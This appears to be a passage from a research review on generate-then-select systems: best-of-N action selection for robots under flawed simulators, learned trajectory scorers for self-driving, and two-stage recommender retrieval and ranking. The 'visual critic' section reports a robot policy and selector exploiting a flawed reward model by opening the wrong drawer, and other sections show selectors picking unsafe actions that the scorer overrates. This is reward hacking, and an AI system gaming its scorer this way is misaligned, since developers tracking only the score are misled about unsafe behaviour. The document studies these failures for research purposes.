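The 60 tasks come from *LIBERO-Safety*, a benchmark by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026). The robot must grasp objects by a safe part, work with people, or avoid obstacles and human hands. Khattar and colleagues ran each task ten times per setting. They counted an episode as a safe completion if the robot reached the goal without breaking any safety constraint.

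### The score and the three errors

The score is the average of a safety score and a progress score. The safety score is 0 if the simulator predicts no violation and falls to −1 as predicted violations add up. The progress score runs from −1 to 1 and rewards approaching the right object, grasping it, lifting it and moving it toward its goal. By this formula, one violation in one of the five steps lowers the score by 0.1, while a new grasp of the right object raises it by 0.2. A chunk that grasps the object and brushes against an obstacle can therefore score higher than a safe chunk that makes no progress.

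Khattar and colleagues tested three errors, one at a time. Output noise adds random error with a standard deviation of 10 cm to each coordinate of the predicted object positions. Under-responsive dynamics make the predicted arm react too weakly to commands, and over-responsive dynamics make it react too strongly. The errors affect only the scoring, not the execution.

The output noise is severe because the scoring formula gives the full transport score when a held object moves 10 cm closer to its target. The spread of scores within a pool was four to five times as large under output noise as under the other two errors. If the smaller spread is close to the real one, Hu and Tang's formula implies that only about 5% of the winner's apparent lead was real.

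### Average gains and selected reversals

Over all 60 tasks, selection helped on average even with a flawed simulator.

| Selector | N | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Output noise | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Under-responsive | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Over-responsive | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Average of the three flawed selectors | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
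| Exact simulator | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |

The flawed selectors produced about half of the exact simulator's gain in safe completion, but only about a fifth of its reduction in violations. With the exact simulator, safe completion had already reached about 50% at N = 5, so the other 70 candidates raised it little further.

On some tasks, larger pools made the results much worse.

| Tasks and error | N | Safe completion | Violations | Episodes per figure |
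|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over a soda can, output noise | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% | 10 |
| Placing a banana, under-responsive | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% | 10 |
| Placing a frying pan, output noise | 5 → 75 | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 10 |
| Working with people, hardest level, over-responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% | 50 |
| Avoiding obstacles, easiest level, over-responsive | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% | 50 |

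Khattar and colleagues picked these rows after seeing the results, because they show the effect. The soda result fell from five successes out of ten to one. Even if the true success rate had not changed, a difference at least this large would arise about one time in seven. With 60 tasks and three kinds of error, chance alone would produce some drops like this.

More runs, with 18 repetitions per task instead of ten, support one of the reversals. Safe completion on the hardest tasks with people fell from 77% to 64% as N increased, but stayed above 80% with the exact simulator. The drop on the obstacle tasks became less clear with the extra runs. In some other groups, results improved with N, or fell and then recovered.

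The frying pan results are the clearest evidence that the failure was in the selector. As N increased from 5 to 75, the average predicted score of the chosen chunks rose from 0.119 to 0.196, but their score in the exact simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. Selecting with the exact simulator completed the task safely every time, so the policy had proposed good actions that the flawed selector did not choose.

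### Accepted and missed violations

A selector can choose an unsafe chunk for two reasons. In an accepted unsafe choice, the simulator predicts the violation, but the chunk's progress score outweighs the penalty. This is a problem with the objective, and it would remain even if every prediction were correct. In a missed unsafe choice, the simulator wrongly predicts no violation.

Khattar and colleagues isolated the simulator's missed violations with a rule called safety-first selection. It discards every chunk with a predicted violation, then picks the remaining chunk with the highest progress score. Any unsafe chunk it picks must have a violation that the simulator missed.

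For output noise, the researchers had saved all 75 candidates from every decision in 400 episodes on the two easier levels. They applied the rule to the first 5 candidates of each decision, then to larger pools up to the full 75. Missed unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The robot's situation was identical in each comparison, so the increase came from the larger pools.

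Part of the increase may come from decisions where the rule chose nothing when the pool was smaller. At N = 5, it found no chunk that looked safe in 268 decisions, which Khattar and colleagues left out of the count. At N = 75, it always found one. If a quarter of those 268 decisions ended in a missed violation at N = 75, they would account for the whole increase. The larger pool would still be the cause, because it supplied a chunk that wrongly looked safe where the rule would otherwise have chosen none.

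Missed unsafe choices also became more common under the other two errors, where the system used the ordinary combined score. They rose from 17 to 50 with under-responsive dynamics and from 16 to 42 with over-responsive dynamics.

A filter on predicted violations cannot remove these choices, because the simulator predicts zero violations for them, as it does for safe chunks. Safety-first selection would make the same choices. If a chunk with zero predicted violations has the highest combined score, it must also have the highest progress score among all chunks with zero predicted violations.

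Khattar and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that no rule based on the selector's own predictions can filter these actions out. A rule could require the predicted arm to stay several centimeters away from every obstacle, which would reject some of the missed violations along with some safe chunks. They did not test such a margin. Without one, the system needs independent evidence about each chunk or a policy that proposes fewer unsafe ones.

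### Unsafe actions in the policy's proposals

Every unsafe chunk in these pools came from the policy, which broke a constraint in 10.3% of episodes without any selection. Its training data is a likely explanation. Cui and colleagues built the training set from 19,664 collision-free demonstrations and left out the hardest level of every task, so the policy had safe movements to copy but no examples labeled unsafe. It may therefore fail to distinguish a movement that touches a hand from a slightly different one that does not, which makes the contact an unflagged error.

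Selection made missed unsafe choices more common, but they stayed at around 1% of decisions. They grew 1.7-fold as the pool grew 15-fold, from N = 5 to N = 75.

Khattar and colleagues used only one policy, so they did not test whether a different generator would prevent the failure. Other policies also propose unsafe actions. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tested 15 policies that complete more than 90% of their tabletop tasks and found that 18% to 28% of their episodes were unsafe.

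Sources disagree on whether more capable policies are safer. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 selectors and other checks for robots, reports that policies that complete more tasks are not safer. In *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), stronger policies were generally safer. The unsafe share of successful episodes ranged from 12.5% for the policy OpenVLA-oft to 37.5% for ACT. If such differences carry over to the pools, the same flawed selector would have fewer unsafe chunks to choose from with some policies than with others.

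### Softer selection and new weights

Khattar and colleagues tried two remedies at N = 75. The first was soft best-of-N, the randomized form of selection that Khalaf and colleagues had studied in language models. The table shows the setting Khattar and colleagues highlight for each error.

| Error | Safe completion, best-of-N | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-N | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
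| Output noise | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Under-responsive | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Over-responsive | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

Each error needed a different setting, and a developer would not know which error a real simulator has. Very soft selection lost most of the benefit.

Under both dynamics errors, soft selection with a flawed simulator safely completed slightly more episodes than best-of-N with an exact simulator, which safely completed 49.8%. The difference is small enough to be chance. If it is real, the five-step score is a poor guide to the whole task, and always choosing the highest-scoring candidate does some harm even when all the simulator's predictions are right.

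The other remedy was to change the weights on safety and progress. For each error, Khattar and colleagues fitted weights that gave the chosen chunks the best scores in the exact simulator. They compared the fitted weights with the original equal ones, using soft selection for both.

| Error | Safe completion, equal → fitted weights | Violations, equal → fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Output noise | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |
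| Under-responsive | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Over-responsive | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |

Under over-responsive dynamics, the fitted weights raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50 on the hardest tasks with people. But they made the under-responsive case worse on both measures. The fit for the two dynamics errors used only three tasks, which may be too few to represent the rest.

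Under output noise, the fitted weight on safety was exactly zero. The noise probably made the predicted violations so unreliable that ignoring them gave better scores. The robot then finished more tasks but broke more constraints, even though Khattar and colleagues fitted the weights on the same tasks they tested on.

### Published gains from small pools

Other researchers report large benefits from best-of-N in robots. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) pairs a policy called OpenVLA with a learned selector. It draws five actions from the policy, fits a normal distribution to them, draws 16 candidates from that distribution and carries out the one with the highest score. On four unfamiliar tasks with a real robot arm, success rose from 35% to 60%, with 40 trials for each method. In simulation the gain was 9 percentage points, but this figure uses the best of several pool sizes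 for each task.

*Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026) presents a system called VERITAS. A vision-language model marks the path the gripper should follow on the first camera image, and the system picks whichever of five candidate action chunks stays closest to that path. Success rose by an average of 12.6% in simulation and 35% on real robots, and in simulation the benefit leveled off beyond eight candidates. Zhang and Shah note that their selector cannot make up for a missing candidate.

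These gains are compatible with Khattar and colleagues' results. The candidate pools were small, and five candidates were also enough for most of the gain in safe completion with the exact simulator. The main figures also count completed tasks without checking separately for safety violations, where the flawed simulators did worst.

The choice of selector can decide whether a larger pool helps. Kwok and colleagues compared their RoboMonkey selector with an earlier one, V-GPS, on the same proposals from OpenVLA, measuring how far each chosen action was from a human demonstrator's. V-GPS made worse choices as the pool grew beyond 8 candidates, while RoboMonkey kept improving up to 64. The test favors RoboMonkey because its selector learned from comparisons based on that same distance. RoboMonkey also reduced the distance by between 5% and 15% when paired with three other policies, so the benefit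 did not depend on one generator.

Hong, Pesaranghader and Yun (2026), in *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute*, found that learned selectors could do better or worse than random choice on the same pools of candidates. Their generator was a motion planner that proposed ways to grasp a moving bottle, and a grasp chosen at random succeeded 47.5% of the time. A neural network trained on a small set of success labels did best with two candidates and fell to 43.7% with the full pool. Decision trees trained on the same labels reached 59.6%, or 69.0% when they also learned from video recordings of past grasps. A nearly perfect selector, which used the results of two earlier attempts at each grasp, reached 85.4% with 16 candidates.

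This result counts against Wan and colleagues' argument that errors average out when a selector ranks candidates from a generator that had no access to the selector's scores. The motion planner had no such access, yet the neural network still did worse than chance. Wan and colleagues also say that research on how far a robot policy can be optimized against a learned selector is "largely undeveloped".

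### A visual critic that prefers the wrong drawer

Some selectors, called visual critics, score a robot's behavior from camera images. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied one called Robometer on a task where the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Over 20,992 simulated attempts, Robometer gave average scores of 0.65 to successes, 0.70 to attempts that opened the upper drawer instead, and 0.14 to other failures.

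Robometer still looked accurate overall. It scored a random success above a random failure 81% of the time, because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognize. But it scored a success above an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 37% of the time.

In one experiment, Luo and colleagues froze the policy, which turns random noise into movements, and trained a selector to choose among 24 fixed noise sequences. Unlike best-of-N, this selector learns from repeated attempts which sequences earn high scores. The table combines five training runs, with 224 test attempts per row.

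| How the noise sequence was chosen | Correct drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 19% | 18% |
| Selector trained on Robometer's scores | 7% | 83% |
| Selector trained on the true result | 77% | 4% |

Here selection did make an error the usual output, and a selector trained on the true result avoided it with the same policy and noise sequences. The error was not rare before selection. The policy had earlier received some training on Robometer's scores, which may have made it more likely to open the wrong drawer.

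In another experiment, Luo and colleagues used Robometer's scores to retrain a different policy, which had not been trained on learned scores before. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but its rate of opening the wrong drawer also rose by 10.9 points, which a developer tracking only the success rate would have missed.

They explain the double increase by noting that, under weak selection pressure, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average of all the outcomes it can replace. Before retraining, attempts that opened the wrong drawer averaged 0.61, slightly below successes at 0.64 but far above the overall average of 0.32. Both outcomes therefore became more common at the expense of other failures. Under strong pressure, the highest scores matter most. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts among the 20,992, 13 had opened the wrong drawer.

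The rule needs only a sample of the original policy's attempts, so developers can apply it before any training. It predicted the result correctly in all nine of Luo and colleagues' retraining studies, and they made seven of those predictions in advance.

They also found a way to repair the scores used for training in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction did not mention back in its original place and redraws the images, and Robometer scores the redrawn images instead. Opening the wrong drawer then earns no reward. On a real robot arm, the original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials. The rate was 24.2% for policies retrained on the ordinary scores and 10.8% for policies retrained on the repaired scores.

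## Driving trajectories proposed by imitation and ranked by a learned scorer

Many planners for self-driving cars also propose several movements and pick one, and their designers deliberately give the two stages different goals. The generator learns to imitate human drivers. It takes camera images, the car's speed and a navigation command, and proposes perhaps 8 to 64 trajectories, each a list of positions and headings for the next four seconds. The selector, usually called a scorer, learns to predict how well each trajectory would score in a simulator on safety, progress and comfort. The car follows the trajectory with the highest predicted score.

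This objective mismatch exists because a recording of human driving contains only one path per scene. Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLOVER* that a trajectory close to that path may still cause a collision or leave the road, while a quite different one may be good. The recording doesn't show how good the alternatives were, but a simulator can score them.

### The NAVSIM scores

Most of this research uses NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded real-world driving. To score a trajectory, NAVSIM steers a simulated car along it for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The first version of the benchmark combines the results into the PDM score (PDMS), named after a "predictive driver model":

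PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12.

The second version uses the extended score, EPDMS:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16.

| Term | What it measures | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| NC | No collision for which the car is at fault | Both |
| DAC | Staying on the drivable area | Both |
| DDC | Driving in the permitted direction | EPDMS |
| TLC | Obeying traffic lights | EPDMS |
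| EP | Progress along the route | Both |
| TTC | Keeping enough time to a possible collision | Both |
| C | Comfort | PDMS |
| LK | Keeping to the lane | EPDMS |
| HC | Comfort, given the car's recent motion | EPDMS |
| EC | Consistency between successive plans | EPDMS |

Progress can take any value from 0 to 1. Most of the other terms are pass or fail. EPDMS waives a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in that scene. Researchers usually report both scores out of 100. A trajectory that passes every check with 80% progress has a PDMS of 92, but one that leaves the drivable area scores zero regardless of its other terms.

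The recorded human drivers average 94.8 PDMS and lose nearly all of the missing points on progress, where they average 87.5. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, report a planner that averages 95.6. Its progress is 93.4, but its collision term is 99.3 against the humans' 100. It therefore beats the human average by getting further in four seconds, while being slightly less safe. (The comparison favors the humans on safety, because the recorded traffic was reacting to the human-driven car.)

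The formula also lets a scorer trade safety for progress. Suppose one trajectory has a 99% chance of staying on the road and makes 80% progress, while another has a 95% chance and makes full progress. If both pass every other check, their predicted scores are 91 and 95. Even if its predictions are accurate, the scorer picks the second trajectory, which is five times as likely to leave the road.

### Training only the closest candidate

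The planner in Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iPad*, shows how errors can survive in the proposals. It produces 64 trajectories and refines them over four rounds. In each round, the loss for the proposals is

min over n of ‖Pₙ − H‖,

where H is the human trajectory, Pₙ is proposal n, and the distance adds up the absolute differences in position and heading. The four rounds have weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, so the final proposals count most.

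Suppose three proposals lie at distances of 2, 9 and 15 from the human path. The loss is the smallest distance, 2, and training moves the first proposal closer. The loss is the same whether the third proposal runs along an empty lane or onto the sidewalk. Training only the closest proposal keeps the set varied. If every proposal had to match the human path, they would end up nearly identical and leave the scorer nothing to choose from. But in a set of 64, the other 63 proposals can contain errors that the loss does not penalize.

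The full loss has three more terms. One trains the scorer to predict the PDMS of all 64 proposals. The other two train networks to predict whether each proposal stays on the road and which vehicles it might hit. These terms teach the system to recognize a bad proposal, but none gives that proposal a better path to match. They may still improve the proposals indirectly, because all parts of the system share the same internal features. The proposals that aren't closest in one scene also get some training, because the generator uses the same weights for every proposal and a different proposal may be closest in the next scene.

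Bad proposals are common. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, examined two planners on their training scenes. For DiffusionDrive, 16.6% of proposals failed the collision check and 15.8% left the drivable area. For MeanFuser, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%.

### A new scorer on a frozen planner

Li and colleagues then changed how both planners choose a trajectory and left them otherwise unchanged. DiffusionDrive proposes 20 trajectories. MeanFuser proposes eight and normally combines them into a final one with a small network. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained that network in *MeanFuser* on human paths, without any simulator score. For MeanFuser, the new scorer therefore replaces a choice based on imitation with one based on simulated driving quality.

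The scorer has nine separate networks, each of which predicts one term of EPDMS, and it combines their predictions using the EPDMS formula. It learns from the simulator's results for the planner's proposals. Few of these proposals lie near the line between passing and failing, where moving a few centimeters can change the score from excellent to zero. Li and colleagues therefore added training trajectories near that line by shifting the human path sideways toward the edge of the road, or forward toward the vehicle ahead, until it reached a chosen margin. The forward shifts aimed for near misses with a gap of 0.5 meters and collisions with overlaps of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 meters. During testing, the scorer chose only among the planner's own proposals.

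| How the trajectory was chosen | DiffusionDrive, EPDMS | MeanFuser, EPDMS |
|---|---|---|
| By the original planner | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| By a scorer trained on the planner's proposals | 89.7 | 90.1 |
| With random trajectories added to its training | 89.7 | 90.2 |
| With designed trajectories added to its training | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| By a perfect selector | 95.9 | 94.3 |

Of the 1.8 points gained on DiffusionDrive, 1.4 came from plain selection and 0.4 from the designed trajectories. Adding the same number of random trajectories instead made almost no difference on DiffusionDrive, so the 0.4-point gain depended on where the added trajectories lay.

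Selection made serious errors less common. With the final scorer, DiffusionDrive left the drivable area in 2.3% of test scenes, compared with 15.8% of its proposals on the training scenes. The difference in scenes is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

Adding the designed trajectories lowered lane keeping slightly on both planners, and lowered progress on DiffusionDrive from 88.15 to 87.96. The comparison with the original MeanFuser is more worrying because, under the first version of the benchmark, the collision term fell from 98.6 to 98.3 and the time-to-collision term from 95.0 to 93.7. The new scorer raised progress from 82.8 to 85.1 and drivable-area compliance from 97.0 to 98.3, and PDMS still rose from 89.0 to 89.9. The formula allows this kind of trade, although neither term declined this way under EPDMS.

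### The distance to the best candidate

The designed trajectories closed only 5.5% of the gap between the plain scorer and a perfect selector on DiffusionDrive, and 6.9% on MeanFuser. Even with these trajectories, the scorer closed less than a quarter of the gap between the original planner's choice and the best trajectory in the pool.

Most failures to stay on the drivable area were selection errors. In 0.7% of scenes, none of DiffusionDrive's 20 proposals stayed on the drivable area, so no selector could have avoided the error. The plain scorer chose a proposal that left the drivable area in 2.5% of scenes. Missing candidates therefore explain about a quarter of these failures on DiffusionDrive, and about 40% on MeanFuser, which has a smaller pool.

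A set of 64 proposals almost always includes good candidates. Ang and colleagues report that in the DrivoR planner, the best proposal averaged 99.3 PDMS and the selected one 93.7. In one version of Rao and colleagues' planner, the figures were 99.8 and 94.8, and the selected trajectory scored zero in 1.9% of scenes.

A larger scorer does not close this gap. Ang and colleagues generated 64 fixed candidates for every scene and trained five scorers on the same pools. The scorer with the smallest image network selected trajectories that averaged 95.0 PDMS on training scenes and 92.4 on new ones. A scorer that used features from a 5-billion-parameter video model averaged 97.7 on training scenes but only 92.8 on new ones. The best candidate in pools from this generator averages about 99.4.

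A scorer may do better with information about what other road users will do next. In *PlanWAM*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict features of the coming seconds that are useful for planning. The full system reduced the number of test scenes with a PDMS of zero from 314 to 237, out of 12,146. Selection errors fell by 87, more than the total reduction of 77, so failures from other causes must have increased by about 10. Giving the predicted features only to the scorer raised PDMS from 93.5 to 93.7, while giving them only to the generator left it at 93.5.

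### Widening the pool and feeding scores back

Ang and colleagues also changed the generator. In the first stage, they train it on good alternatives to the human path. For each training scene, a program builds 261 trajectories with different speeds, braking patterns and positions on the road. The simulator scores up to 180 of them, and at most eight that score well and differ from one another become training targets. Training moves the nearest proposal toward each target, so it now corrects several proposals per scene instead of one.

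The second stage uses the scorer's judgments to improve the generator, in alternating steps:

1. The generator proposes trajectories, the simulator scores them, and the scorer learns from the results.
2. A frozen copy of the generator proposes trajectories, and the scorer selects targets from them. It picks those with high overall scores and those that no other proposal matches or beats on every term.
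3. The generator learns to cover these targets, with a penalty for moving too far from the frozen copy.

| PDMS results for 64 proposals | DrivoR baseline | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average proposal | 79.7 | 73.7 | 82.8 |
| Number of proposals below 50 | 9.1 | 12.2 | 6.8 |
| Best proposal | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Selected proposal | 93.7 | 94.1 | 94.5 |

The first stage made the average proposal worse and added about three bad ones per scene, but the selected trajectory improved. However, the scorer had also trained on the new proposals.

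When Ang and colleagues updated the generator and scorer together in the second stage, instead of alternating between them, PDMS fell below 10. They attribute the drop to drift, as the generator was learning from an imperfect scorer that was itself changing. They do not describe the resulting trajectories, so it is unclear whether the generator had learned to produce flawed trajectories that the scorer overrated or training had become unstable.

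They also prove a condition under which an imperfect scorer can safely guide the generator. Let p be the share of good trajectories among the proposals and q their share among the scorer's targets. If training shifts a fraction α of the generator's output toward the targets, the share of good trajectories rises by at least

α(q − p) − η,

where η is the largest unintended change. About 35% of proposals had a perfect PDMS, compared with 70% of those that the scorer rated at 95 or above. With α = 0.2 and no unintended change, the share would rise from 35% to 42%.

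This guarantee covers only the overall share of good trajectories, so a rare error can still spread. If an error made up 1% of proposals but 3% of the targets, the same update would raise its share to 1.4% while overall quality improved. Repeated rounds could increase it further. Retraining the scorer on fresh simulator results may correct its mistake before the error spreads further, if the simulator detects the error.

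The wider pool caused one problem that PDMS does not measure. The scorer rates each trajectory separately, so when two different maneuvers have nearly equal scores, its choice can switch from one moment to the next. Successive plans were consistent enough to pass the extended comfort check only 35% of the time, compared with 78% for a version of the planner trained only on human paths. Even a perfect selector could switch this way if it ranked trajectories only by PDMS. Ang and colleagues reduced the problem by lowering each candidate's score according to its distance from the second planner's trajectory. This raised the pass rate to 76% and EPDMS from 89.3 to 90.4, but lowered progress from 92 to 87.

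### Replaying archived failures

As a generator improves, its proposals contain fewer failures for the scorer to learn from. Rao and colleagues therefore keep an archive of 3,072 trajectories for each training scene. They create these by bending the human path, then score them in the simulator. About half of the archived trajectories from real scenes have a perfect score, and a third score zero.

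The scorer trains on the generator's 64 current proposals and on 64 trajectories from the archive, which count a quarter as much. Normally, 24 of the archived trajectories have high scores, 24 have medium scores, eight have low scores, and eight are complete failures that score zero.

Adding replay did not help in the one comparison where nothing else changed. PDMS fell from 94.53 to 94.42, and the share of selected trajectories that scored zero rose from 2.03% to 2.15%, about 15 more scenes. Rao and colleagues trained each version only once, so the difference may be due to chance. They kept replay in their main planner but did not test that planner without it.

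The designed trajectories of Li and colleagues did help, perhaps because they put near misses and violations side by side, whereas the archive covers the whole range of scores. The two studies used different planners and scorers, so this explanation remains untested. The replay result also comes from ordinary test scenes. A scorer that remembers old failures might be more useful if the generator later started producing them again, but Rao and colleagues did not test this.

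### Larger pools and unfamiliar candidates

Two studies varied the number of proposals. Ang and colleagues obtained 93.9 PDMS with 32 proposals, 94.5 with 64 and 94.4 with 96, and suggest that the largest pool may be slightly harder to rank. Guo and colleagues found that PDMS kept rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of proposals. The number of proposals is part of the generator's design, so these results compare different generators. Neither study kept a trained scorer fixed while adding candidates, so the results do not show whether errors that the scorer overrates become more common in larger pools.

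Rao and colleagues tested fixed scorers on another generator's candidates. Their full planner has a second stage that adjusts all 64 initial trajectories. In a sample of 128 scenes, this raised the candidates' average PDMS from 75.2 to 81.1. The table shows the average PDMS of the selected trajectories over the full test set.

| Scorer | Initial trajectories | Adjusted trajectories |
|---|---|---|
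| Trained on initial trajectories | 94.4 | 93.5 |
| Trained on adjusted trajectories | 93.9 | 94.7 |

The scorer from the first stage made a worse choice when given better candidates, as *ExecDiffuser* also found for a vehicle planner. Retraining the scorer on the new candidates eliminated the 0.9-point drop. The drop is small compared with the failures in simulated robots, but it shows that a scorer's accuracy depends on the generator that supplied its training examples.

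### Tests beyond the training metric

The NAVSIM scorers learn to predict the results of the same simulator that researchers then use to judge them. The test scenes are new, but a mistake in the simulator would affect both the training labels and the final score. For example, recorded vehicles do not react if the planned car cuts in front of them, so a good PDMS doesn't show how real drivers would respond. If the simulator misses a danger, PDMS also can't reveal the kind of missed unsafe choices that Khattar and colleagues found.

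Some of the reported gains are also small enough for the choice of saved model version to matter. Rao and colleagues test several saved versions from each training run and report the best result on the test benchmark, which favors versions that were lucky on those scenes. Li and colleagues chose their versions on separate validation scenes and averaged three training runs, so their gain of 0.4 points is more reliable than its size suggests.

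Results on harder tests are mixed. Navhard is a NAVSIM test that adds rendered continuations of each scene in which other vehicles react. The planner by Ang and colleagues scored 48.3 EPDMS on it, the same as DrivoR, although it had led DrivoR by 0.8 points on the standard PDMS test.

HUGSIM goes further by updating the camera images after every action, so mistakes can build up. It uses scenes from four other driving datasets. The two-stage planner that Rao and colleagues trained only on NAVSIM scenes averaged 95.1 PDMS on the standard test, but completed on average only 55% of a HUGSIM route. Its second stage raised the overall HUGSIM score from 36.9 to 44.0, but slightly lowered the score on the most extreme scenes. Like PDMS, the HUGSIM score covers collisions, time to collision, road position and comfort, so HUGSIM changes the scenes more than the objective. These results compare whole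 planners, and do not show whether collisions were more common among the selected trajectories than among the proposals.

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained a scorer on human behavior instead of simulator results, using 11,162 recordings in which a person took over from a car's driving system. The scorer learns to prefer candidates close to the recorded path, but it also learns to lower the recorded path's score in the six seconds before a takeover, when the system may have been making a mistake. The candidates include the system's own plans, randomly altered versions of them, and the person's correction moved earlier. Some of these earlier corrections leave the drivable area, so this scorer also has errors to reject.

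This scorer selects better training examples for the driving system and never chooses a trajectory on the road. It replaces the recorded path only if another candidate scores clearly higher. In realistic reconstructions of recorded scenes, the retrained system succeeded 81.6% of the time, up from 70.9% before retraining. Training directly on the recorded paths raised the rate only to 75.3%. Selection can therefore improve driving even when the scorer did not learn from the test metric.

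## Retrievers and rankers in search and recommendation

Search engines and recommender systems use two stages because they must choose quickly from so many items. A video platform may have millions of videos and a fraction of a second to pick a few. A fast generator, called a retriever, narrows the millions to hundreds, and a slower selector, called a ranker, orders those. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) lists YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest among the platforms that use this two-stage design.

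The retriever is fast because it does most of its computation in advance. It usually represents each item and the user or search query as lists of numbers, then picks the items that match best. The ranker processes the user and the item together, which is more accurate but has to be repeated for every candidate.

In the driving studies, the pool almost always contained a good trajectory. A retriever discards nearly the whole catalog, so it can easily discard the best item. Researchers can measure these missing candidates because they know everything the retriever could have proposed. Hron and colleagues divide the loss from each recommendation into two parts:

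- The retriever's part is the value of the best item in the catalog minus the value of the best item in the pool.
- The ranker's part is the value of the best item in the pool minus the value of the item shown.

A perfect selector would remove only the ranker's part of the loss. The system's regret is its total loss over time. If a system learns to recommend the best items, its regret grows more and more slowly. If regret grows linearly, the average loss per recommendation never disappears.

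### A deadlock between retriever and ranker

Two stages that each learn well alone can fail when combined. *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with LinUCB, a standard learning rule that estimates each item's value, adds a bonus for uncertainty and picks the item with the highest total. The bonus makes the system try unfamiliar items, and it shrinks as users respond to them. LinUCB is close to optimal in a single-stage system.

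Their example has three items and two retrievers, each of which nominates one item. The first retriever has only item A, with an average value of 0.50. The second chooses between B, worth 0.25, and C, worth 0.75. The ranker has been in use for longer and already has accurate values for all three. The deadlock then develops as follows:

1. The second retriever has no data, so B and C start with the same large bonus.
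2. When it nominates C, the ranker shows C. Users respond, and C's bonus shrinks.
3. B now has the larger bonus, so the retriever nominates B.
4. The ranker shows A instead, because A is better than B.
5. The retriever gets no feedback on B, so B's bonus stays large and the retriever nominates B again.

From then on, the system shows A and loses 0.25 each time, or about 250 over 1,000 recommendations. The ranker is choosing correctly, since a perfect selector would also choose A over B. A less trained ranker would sometimes try B, and the retriever would learn that B is poor. In simulations, training the ranker more made the combined system worse.

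The deadlock arises because the two stages start with different amounts of uncertainty, which LinUCB controls through a regularization setting. If both stages used the same features and started with the same uncertainty, the two-stage system would behave exactly like a single-stage one.

Hron and colleagues propose synchronizing the stages. Whenever the retriever's estimate for the item it nominated is less certain than the ranker's, the retriever copies the ranker's estimate and uncertainty. In the example, the retriever nominates B, receives the value 0.25, and soon settles on C. In simulation, this removed the deadlock, and a better-trained ranker now improved the results. They tested it only on this three-item problem. Synchronization would also copy a ranker's mistakes. If the ranker wrongly valued C at 0.20, the retriever would keep nominating B.

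### A retriever with too few features

A retriever can also miss the best item when it has complete feedback. To save time, retrievers often use fewer features than the ranker. In the 2021 paper's example with three new items, the first retriever always nominates item 1, and the second chooses between items 2 and 3. The second retriever receives two numbers for each item and scores the item by their weighted sum.

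| Item | Numbers the second retriever sees | True value | Its score after training on all items | Its score after training on items 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, −1 | 0.25 | −0.375 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 1.00 | 0.375 | 1.00 |

Items 1 and 3 have opposite numbers, so if item 3 scores x, item 1 has to score −x. Training on all items minimizes the squared error

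(1 − x)² + (0.25 + x)²,

which is smallest at x = 0.375. Item 2 scores 0.50, so the retriever always nominates it and never item 3. The ranker has all the features and would learn to prefer item 3, but it can only choose between items 1 and 2. It shows item 2, and the system loses half the possible value every time. More data would not help, because these scores already reflect the true averages.

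Training the second retriever only on its own items solves the problem here. But Hron and colleagues construct another case in which that method makes the retriever nominate the worst of its three items, while training on all items makes it nominate the best, so neither method works in every case. Although both stages predict the same reward, the retriever still has an objective mismatch, because it minimizes its average error while the system needs it to find the single best item.

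Hron and colleagues' experiments gave better results than these worst cases. On a task built from Amazon product reviews, two-stage systems clearly outperformed single-stage ones with the same limited features, and adding retrievers improved the results. Most of the loss came from missing candidates when there were few retrievers, and from the ranker when there were many. About 10% of the items were good, so ten retrievers choosing at random from separate parts of the catalog would nominate at least one good item 65% of the time. The researchers had no access to a live platform, so it is unclear how often real systems resemble the harmful examples.

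### Items that leave no data

A live recommender learns from a log of what it showed and how users responded. The ranker's choices determine what enters the log, and developers use the log to retrain both the retriever and the ranker. If the retriever never returns an item, or the ranker always places it too low to be shown, the log contains no evidence of the item's value.

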